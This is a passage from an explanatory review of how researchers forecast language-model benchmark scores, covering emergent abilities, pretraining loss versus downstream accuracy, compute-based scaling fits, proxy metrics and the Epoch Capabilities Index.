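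The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers can both rise even when the probabilities of the options have to add up to 1. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model faces two questions with two options each, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. The average log-probability is −2.31 for both the right and the wrong answers. A larger model that gives every option 0.50 has an average of −0.69 for both. Both averages have risen, although the larger model is only guessing. A forecaster could track the gap between the two averages instead, but it stays roughly flat until they separate, so it would give little advance notice.

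Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off between a smooth trend and a close link to accuracy. They scored models on arithmetic and on questions in Persian, using both the probability of the correct option and that option's share of the total probability on the listed options. The plain probability had no sharp rise and was easier to extrapolate, but it was less closely related to accuracy, especially on the Persian questions. A good forecast of it would therefore have been less useful for predicting how many questions a future model would get right.

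### Gains and losses that cancel

Wu and Lo mainly wanted to explain why average scores stay flat for so long before they rise. A flat average doesn't have to mean that nothing is changing. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and five models of increasing size score as follows:

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
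| 3 | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The average stays the same across the first three models, although the scores on both halves change. It rises only when both halves improve at once.

Wu and Lo found something like this on real tests. They ran 56 language models on MMLU and scored each answer as −(1 − s)², where s is the correct option's share, so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst score. They sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, measured by the average score of the models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is around the compute level where MMLU accuracy starts to climb.

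Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale at first and then improved. Performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly offset each other. The overall score began to rise at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started improving again. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed similar opposing trends, to varying degrees.

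One of the easy questions asks which product comes from cacao seeds. In a family of models trained on the same text, the 70-million-parameter model assigned "chocolate" a 37 percent share of the probability, the 160-million-parameter model 71 percent, and the billion-parameter model 32 percent. Wu and Lo compare this to double descent, in which larger networks first overfit their training data and then, beyond a certain size, generalise better again.

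For the hard questions, they think smaller models learn a misleading shortcut. For example, one question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 0.18. The models gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". However, they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which a model that ignored the negation would have no reason to prefer, so the example is weaker evidence for the shortcut.

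The sorting may exaggerate the pattern too. Wu and Lo used the small models' scores to decide which questions were easy, then plotted the same models' scores on those questions. If several small models happened to favour the right letter on a question, that question would be classed as easy, and larger models that didn't happen to favour the same letter would seem to get worse. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would show how much of the pattern remains.

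Slice-and-Sandwich is a method for forecasting the rise using only models below the threshold and three difficulty groups instead of ten. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both to larger models and averages them. It then converts the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models. The comparison method fits an S-shaped curve directly to the small models' accuracies. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise, which the S-shaped curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did fairly well but missed how much the improvement would speed up.

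This result is promising, since the average score alone gave no sign of the rise, but the test was lenient. Wu and Lo set the threshold from where accuracy jumped, so they already knew when the rise would come. Someone making a real forecast would have only the models that existed at the time. When Wu and Lo lowered the MMLU cutoff from about 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, their preferred version of the method no longer captured the trend. Their main comparison also consists of graphs, with no measured error for either forecast.

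The choice of curves also partly determines the result. They used a quadratic for the hard questions, and a quadratic that falls and then levels off must eventually rise. More flexible curves (of degree 4 or 6 for the hard group, or 7 for the easy one) gave poor forecasts. When they sorted and scored the questions by accuracy instead, the U shape on hard questions mostly disappeared, because accuracy there stayed near zero. They found no opposing trends on ARC, HellaSwag or a third test where average scores rise steadily. This fits their explanation, but it also means the method is of little use on such tests.

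### Equal loss, different ability

Pretraining loss is a smooth metric, and researchers have long used it to compare models, assuming that lower loss means better downstream results. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by comparing the downstream performance of models trained to almost the same loss.

The researchers needed text with a known lowest possible loss, so they generated it from a random grammar, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to this minimum. They usually measured ability by freezing the model and training a simple classifier on its internal activations, a technique called linear probing. On the grammar text, for example, the classifier had to identify parts of a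 sentence's structure.

Models with nearly the same loss differed in downstream accuracy in three situations. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped improving. Larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the text from the language model. In the third situation, the researchers trained a model with an extra objective designed to harm its downstream results without changing its loss.

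| Model on the grammar text | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose internal activations are just the correct probabilities for the missing word. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results on both tasks, so predicting words perfectly doesn't ensure that a model represents sentence structure in a way that other tasks can use.

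Liu and colleagues explain how this can happen with a language made only of opening and closing brackets, where every sentence has equal numbers of each. A model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the others, or by combining many random features that happen to produce the right output. Both methods predict the bracket perfectly, but only a model that counts can easily learn to measure how unbalanced a new string is.

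They also found a measurement that distinguished models with equal loss. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They measured this by adding up the curvature of the loss L along every parameter θ:

Tr(H) = Σ ∂²L / ∂θᵢ²

A smaller value means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a value of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, while the model with the harmful objective had a value of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent. Flatness also increased with model size and with longer training. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the random noise in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions even after the loss has reached its minimum. This proof begins to explain why flatness changes in a regular way. But the evidence comes from artificial text and models with at most 730 million parameters,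 and the researchers lacked the resources to get near the minimum loss on real text.

More recent experiments have found similar mismatches in ordinary language models. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Nexus* (2026) presents a training method that improved the benchmark results of models with up to 3 billion parameters but left their loss nearly unchanged. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies only weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better downstream results, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse.

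Longer training helped for Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't always. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models of electrical brain recordings. As training continued, one model's loss improved from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average downstream score after further training on the tasks dropped from 59.05 to 57.07 percent. Because these aren't language models, the result shows only that loss can improve while downstream scores get worse, not how often this happens in language models.

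Some apparent mismatches are mostly noise. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports that two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in loss and by only 0.3 percentage points in average accuracy over seven tasks. Models this small score near chance on several of those tasks, so the comparison could hardly have detected an advantage. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers eight models of about that size. All seven that used the new training techniques beat the baseline on average accuracy, and models with lower loss generally had higher accuracy, although the two rankings didn't match exactly. The researchers dropped five of their original ten tests because the scores didn't distinguish between the models.

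*LLMs on the Line* (2025) sets a clearer limit on Liu and colleagues' result. Models that reach a similar loss on the same pretraining data tend to have similar losses on many downstream tasks, even if their architectures are very different. The choice of pretraining data matters much more than the architecture. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same text had similar scores at the same loss. However, *LLMs on the Line* measures loss on the downstream tasks, not accuracy. Two models with the same task loss could still differ in accuracy because of the probabilities they assign to wrong answers.

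Pretraining loss is therefore a fairly good guide when models differ a lot in loss and share the same training data, but a poor one for choosing between models whose losses are close. Flatness might help with the close cases. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) lists it among proposed alternatives to loss, but notes that developers still widely use loss to monitor training and select models. A developer who relies on loss may work out from small models how accuracy depends on it, then change the data, the training method or the shape of the network for the large model. The accuracy forecast for the large model could then be wrong even if the loss forecast is exactly right.

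## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

The most direct test of a metric's predictive value is to use results from smaller models to forecast how a model that hasn't been trained yet will score. Some research groups report errors of only a few percentage points, while another found that most of the benchmarks it examined follow no regular trend. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups used different metrics and very different ranges of compute, and some left out tasks that small models couldn't do.

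### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known early example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then tried to predict something easier to interpret, GPT-4's ability to solve the Python programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

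The obvious metric would have been the plain pass rate. OpenAI instead took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and fitted a power law:

−(mean log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm helps because small models rarely solve the harder problems. A rise in the pass rate on one problem from 0.1 to 1 percent barely changes the average pass rate, but it raises the logarithm as much as a rise from 10 to 100 percent would. A forecaster can therefore see progress on hard problems long before the average pass rate changes much. The formula has the same form as the one for exact match on a long answer.

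Suppose one small model has a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute and a mean log pass rate of −4, and another has a thousandth of the compute and a mean of −2. Their typical pass rates are then about 2 and 14 percent (e^−4 and e^−2). The hundredfold increase in compute halved the quantity on the left of the formula, from 4 to 2. The further thousandfold increase to the large model's compute should reduce it to about 0.71, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 49 percent.

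The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began, so it could not have adjusted the metric to fit GPT-4's results. It did not publish numerical errors for these forecasts.

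The mean log pass rate is not very useful for describing what a model can do. A model that solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time has a mean log pass rate of −1.20, and so does a model that solves both 30 percent of the time. Their average pass rates are 50 and 30 percent. GPT-4 scored 67 percent on the whole of HumanEval, but nobody could have calculated that figure from the published forecasts, even if the forecasts had been perfect.

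OpenAI also noted that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Two stages, from compute to loss to accuracy

Forecasters of multiple-choice scores have often predicted a loss first, then used it to predict accuracy. For Llama 3, Meta fitted one curve from training compute to the loss on the correct answer, and another from that loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* that this covered only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, and took at least 5 percent of the compute needed for the target model. They wanted a method that needed less compute and worked for many benchmarks.

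Researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the benchmark scores of two larger models from the OLMo 2 family. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The small models had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets, and training them took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets combined.

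The first stage predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer's text divided by its length in bytes. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the formula is

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The second stage converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

All the letters other than N, D and L are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The second stage can also use versions of the models saved partway through training, which increased the number of data points from 16 to about 1,400.

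The forecasts were within about 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both target models on four of the eight benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (social situations). Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The worst forecast was for the smaller target on ARC Challenge, which scored about 62 percent against a forecast of about 51.

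The next table shows how the errors of the two stages combine for the 7-billion-parameter target. Each error is a percentage of the true value. The middle column gives the second stage's error when it used the target's actual loss.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy from the true loss | Error in the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
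| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

On ARC Challenge, both stages were too pessimistic and their errors added up. On Social IQa, the errors partly cancelled out, so the final forecast was more accurate than the errors in each stage would suggest. Forecasters can't rely on errors cancelling out, because they don't know the direction of each error until the target model is trained.

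An error in the loss also changes the accuracy forecast more where the second curve is steeper. According to the published constants, an error of 0.01 in task loss changes the forecast by up to 2.3 percentage points on HellaSwag but by at most 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA. This is why the accuracy forecast for CommonsenseQA could be fairly good despite a large error in the loss.

The task loss ignores the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues showed partly determine accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues therefore also tried a loss that includes them. When they used the target model's true value of this loss, their accuracy forecasts were off by 2.75 percent on average, compared with 3.6 percent for the task loss. But the full forecast, which also requires predicting the loss, became much worse for MMLU, with an error of 18.3 percent instead of 1.3. The new loss varies so little between models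 that a small mistake in forecasting it has a large effect on the accuracy forecast. On PIQA, for instance, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing and 0.65 to 83 percent accuracy.

Loss on ordinary web text worked surprisingly well as the intermediate step in the forecast. Its average error for the smaller target model was 3.1 percent, against 5.2 percent for task loss, mainly because it was far more accurate on the two ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have many more questions than the other benchmarks, so chance affects their scores less. They also expect task loss to work for a wider range of tasks. Their recommendation is reasonable, but eight benchmarks are too few to settle which loss predicts scores better.

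The ladder can provide some warning of a bad forecast. The researchers measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of the largest ladder model. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the second stage (a correlation of 0.82 over ten benchmarks). A developer could check these fluctuations before training the large model.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

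Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters can leave out the loss altogether. These researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20, which is roughly the most efficient use of compute, and fitted

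−log Q = A / C^α

where C is the training compute and Q is the accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a test with four options, and another with ten times the compute scores 62.5 percent. The rescaled scores, Q, are 0.2 and 0.5, so −log Q falls from 1.61 to 0.69. If −log Q falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in compute, the next two models should score about 81 and 91 percent. The formula has only two constants, but it can produce a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

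The researchers tested the formula by fitting its constants on models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then forecasting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. A more flexible formula, a power law with a bend in it, had an average error of 2.5 points.

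They also built their own versions of the two-stage method and compared them with the direct formula on the same models. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-stage versions had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The formula with a bend fitted the smaller models more closely than the direct formula, but its forecasts were worse, with an average error of 2.0 points. A good fit to existing results is therefore weak evidence that a metric will forecast new ones.

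Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion about skipping the loss. Their one-stage formula did worse than their two-stage method on four of the eight benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA its forecast didn't change with model size. But they fitted seven constants to the final results of 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to results from dozens of training budgets. The disagreement may therefore be more about the amount of data for each constant than about whether predicting a loss first is useful. Krajewski and colleagues also built the rival two-stage method they tested, and they tested it over a much shorter range than Bhagia and colleagues had designed theirs for.

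The direct formula has several limits. It works only for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and many developers now train small models on far more text than the efficient ratio because such models are cheaper to run. The researchers extended the formula to cover this case:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

Its average error was 1.8 percentage points on held-out models, which included all those trained on 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study.

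Both versions also assume that a large enough model would answer every question correctly. If the benchmark's answer key contains errors, the true ceiling is below 100%, and forecasts near the top will be too optimistic unless the formula includes that ceiling.

The constants also apply to only one way of training. When the researchers trained models on web text alone, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on programming and maths tests fell to chance level. The formula still fitted eight other benchmarks well, but only after the researchers re-estimated its constants. They did not test models that had gone through the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and produce the models people use.

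### How often the trend is regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such regular trends are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted the score on each task against the models' loss on a sample of text. The trend was regular for 18 tasks (39 percent), meaning that the points lay close to a simple curve that becomes a straight line when the loss is rescaled.

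The researchers sorted the other 28 tasks into five types. On the first type, larger models did worse. On the second, scores changed direction as model size increased. The third was too noisy for a clear curve, and the fourth had no visible trend. The fifth was "breakthrough" tasks, where scores followed an S-shaped curve that is difficult to extend from its flat part.

Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of the curves and did not measure forecast errors, so the 39 percent figure doesn't mean that forecasts would fail on the other 61 percent. A forecaster who had models from the rising part of an S-shaped curve might do quite well, and more questions might reveal a trend in some of the noisy tasks. But the result shows that a developer can't assume that scores on a well-known benchmark will follow a simple curve.

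They also found that the trend can change with the text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When they measured the loss on C4 text, both groups had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at HellaSwag for the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching between the two texts even changed which training data looked better.

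A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Models trained on C4 predict code poorly, so they have a higher loss on RedPajama, although they may understand everyday scenes just as well as the other models. Changing which loss is plotted moves one group of points sideways relative to the other without changing any model's ability.

The way evaluators set up a task matters too. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate project, DataDecide, so Lourie and colleagues could compare the trends after measuring the loss on the same text. The trends looked clearly different on three tasks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The two projects used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the project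 without a visible trend had covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

One of the ten overlapping tasks was unusable because the first project's testing software contained wrong answers. Such errors can make regular improvement look irregular, which is another reason to be careful with the 39 percent figure. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques may eventually make these trends more reliable.

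### Learning the curve from other training runs

Two methods from 2026 use more information from each model than its average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one of them, which replaces the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained it on public records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu forecasts a new model's later accuracies from those in the first 20 percent of training and from the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens of ordinary text. A normal scaling law would use only the average loss on those tokens.

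NeuNeu's average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. On HellaSwag, the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, but on BoolQ only from 6.5 to 5.3. NeuNeu also did better than the standard curves on 13 tasks it had not been trained on, even though the curves were fitted to those tasks. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

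Most of this improvement comes from the earlier accuracies. A version of NeuNeu that received only those accuracies, with no loss information, achieved about 90 percent of the reduction in error. Adding the token probabilities provided the other 10 percent, while adding the average loss instead didn't improve the forecasts. Plain accuracy had looked like a poor basis for forecasts, but it was the most valuable input once a network had been trained on thousands of other accuracy curves.

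The comparison isn't quite even because the two methods used different information. The standard curve used the new model's true future loss, which nobody would have in practice. But it was fitted to other training runs and, unlike NeuNeu, didn't use the new model's early scores. Adjusting the curve to those scores might have closed part of the gap.

NeuNeu's forecasting task is also easier than the ones researchers at OpenAI and Apple attempted. A developer has to begin training the large model before using NeuNeu, and the forecast covers at most a fivefold increase in training. The forecast can help a developer decide whether to stop a bad run. In predicting which of two runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the standard curve.

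### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

The other method, from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), tests how well a model can follow a solution that it may be unable to write. The researchers give the model a problem with an expert's worked solution and, at each token of the solution, record the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. A model that can't finish an olympiad problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step when given the previous ones.

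They turn these probabilities into ten measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model is. They average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which produces 80 proxy metrics from one pass over the solution. The expert can be a person or a stronger model, and the solution doesn't have to be correct.

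In one test, the researchers ranked 18 models from six families on difficult maths, science and programming benchmarks. They used four benchmarks to learn a weighted combination of the 80 metrics, then used it to rank the models on two others. The average rank correlation with the true results was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36. A single proxy metric reached 0.54, so much of the gain came from combining several. However, the researchers fitted the weights using scores from 60 percent of the models, which were also in the final ranking, although on different benchmarks.

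The second test used tiny models to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with a billion parameters. The best of 80 proxy metrics put more than 85 percent of the pairs of collections in the right order (guessing would get 50 percent), using roughly a hundred-thousandth of the large model's training compute. Ranking the collections by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy metric to do equally well, because such small models mostly score near chance. A developer who had to choose one of the 80 metrics beforehand might get worse results.

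The third test most resembles the other forecasts. For OLMo-3-7B, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to results from the first 80,000 steps of training and forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points for forecasts based on the proxy metrics, 5.9 for those based on loss on web text and 5.5 for those based on compute.

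| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy metrics had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. They helped mainly by avoiding very large errors. The curves predict accuracy from the proxy metric, so a developer making a real forecast would first have to predict the proxy's value at the end of training. The researchers tested that step separately over about a fourfold increase in compute, and the average error was 3 percent of the proxy's range.

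No single proxy metric performed best in all three tests, so a developer has to choose one for each purpose, using benchmarks whose results are already known. The researchers have not examined how sensitive the forecasts are to that choice. All the training-time results also come from one model design at one size.

### Why the findings differ

The average errors look similar across most of these studies, but the forecasts differ in difficulty. The table compares how much more compute the target had than the largest or latest model used in the fit. For the model ladder, this is the target's compute divided by the largest ladder model's compute.

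| Forecast | Increase in compute | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on parts of HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | not published |
| Model ladder, 7 billion parameters | about 80 times | 3.8 points |
| Model ladder, 13 billion parameters | about 200 times | 4.2 points |
| Direct formula | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| NeuNeu | up to 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points |
| Proxy metrics | about 18 times, within one run | 2.4 points |

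Forecast errors usually grow with the gap in compute between the small models and the target. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder from 3.2 to 0.1 percent of the smaller target's compute, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3 to about 12 percent. They also used the full ladder to forecast the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters and almost 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. These forecasts were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but the errors were larger overall.

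Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, looked for the point at which forecasts break down. They used Pythia, a family of public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured the chance of solving a maths problem at least once in k attempts. The formula for a whole benchmark was

−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

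with separate constants for each k. They repeatedly forecast the largest model's result and each time allowed themselves only models below some limit of compute. The forecasts became reliable when the limit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, or about 30 for 10,000 attempts per problem. With only smaller models, the constants themselves changed a lot from one fit to the next.

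They also replaced compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct reference solution. The constants in this version stayed stable even when the models in the fit had 100,000 times less compute than the target. Despite this stability, the forecasts were only about as accurate as those based on compute, slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many.

These limits come from one family of fairly weak models, so they don't contradict OpenAI's success over a factor of 1,000. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales and had removed the problems its small models couldn't solve.

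That kind of selection matters in most of these studies. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The model ladder depends on a favourable test format, in which software compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. People more often want to know whether a model can pick the right letter from a list of options, and small models score at chance level on this. The 7-billion-parameter target's accuracy in the letter format rose quickly only after about 70,000 training steps. The researchers needed results from the first half of the target's own training to forecast this accuracy on MMLU.

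These forecasts mostly show how fast a visible ability will improve. They provide much less evidence about when an ability will first appear, which was the original worry about emergent abilities. OpenAI's use of repeated attempts makes an ability detectable earlier by finding rare successes. Expert solutions may make it detectable earlier still, since a model can follow a solution before it has any successes. But Patel and colleagues tested their accuracy forecasts on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, and not yet on the hard reasoning problems where the method would be most useful.

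The other main difference between the studies is how much the training recipe varies. The model ladder and the direct formula compare models with the same design and data mixture, so the models differ mostly in scale. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on different data and at two projects with different methods. In the NeuNeu study, the standard curve from loss to accuracy had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Forecasts based on the abilities shared by public models must account for such differences from the start.

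Within a fixed training recipe, task loss predicted larger models' scores well on benchmarks with many questions and little noise. Log accuracy predicted well over short ranges of scale once models were clearly above chance. For code, the mean log pass rate worked over the longest range, on problems that small models sometimes solved. Across different recipes, plain loss on web text did poorly, while combinations of proxy metrics ranked models well. For a run already under way, its earlier accuracies were the best predictor.

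These relations are fitted to data, and none has a theoretical explanation. In the Pythia study, the fitted value of E on GSM8K was about 2 for a single attempt. Taken literally, this would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above about 14 percent (e^−2). OpenAI had already reported 92 percent for GPT-4, though with written-out reasoning and after training on some of the benchmark's practice questions. The formula was useful for forecasting the next Pythia model, but its limit applied at most to models trained the way Pythia was.

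## Common scales that place many tests on one line

Even a metric that forecasts well stops being useful once models reach the top of the test. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

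A much better model than Astra could now solve only about one more problem on Tier 4. When the test launched, the best model had solved only two or three problems, so weaker models could hardly score lower. Tier 4 was therefore useful for tracking progress for little more than a year. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to connect tests of different difficulty.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

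A latent ability scale does this by assuming that each model has a hidden ability and each item a difficulty, both measured in the same units. The usual formula adds one number, a, to the one that Rasch used for questionnaires:

P(correct) = logistic(a × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The slope a determines how quickly that chance changes as ability rises. Researchers see only which answers were right or wrong, so they find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make those results most likely.

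Suppose three models take one or both of two tests, each made up of equally hard items with a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not tested |
| Y | 95% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

Model Y took both tests. Its log-odds of a correct answer are 3 on the old test and −1 on the new one, so the new test is 4 units harder. If the old test has a difficulty of 0, models X, Y and Z have abilities of 1, 3 and 6. X and Z have no test in common, so placing them on the same scale requires Y or another model that took both tests.

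The estimated gap between Y and Z depends heavily on the new test's slope. If that slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the new test's difficulty at 3.5 and Z's ability at 4.5, and the gap would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. Researchers can't determine the slope from one linking model. They need several models of different ability that took both tests, and these are often scarce when a test is new.

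### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this kind of formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, and each model has one ability value, which Epoch can estimate even if the model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. According to Epoch's figures, the highest ability value to date rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

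The zero point and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so these values don't mean that Astra is 11 percent more able than GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as the drawback of combining many benchmarks. The ECI can draw on far more tests than a scale tied to something outside the tests, such as human working time, but it is harder to interpret.

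In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. That implies an earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace therefore seems to have increased once and then stayed about the same.

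Like any claim about the pace of progress, this one depends on the scale. If the slope on the newest benchmarks were too low, recent progress would look faster than it was, as with model Z.

Epoch's values can also change after a model's release, because each fit estimates all the models and benchmarks together. The value for o1 was 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. At 14 points a year, the difference is about ten days of progress, so it hardly affects the trend. It matters more when comparing two models only half a point apart or scoring a forecast made with an older edition.

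The choice of models can have a larger effect. Anthropic has a similar index for its own models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

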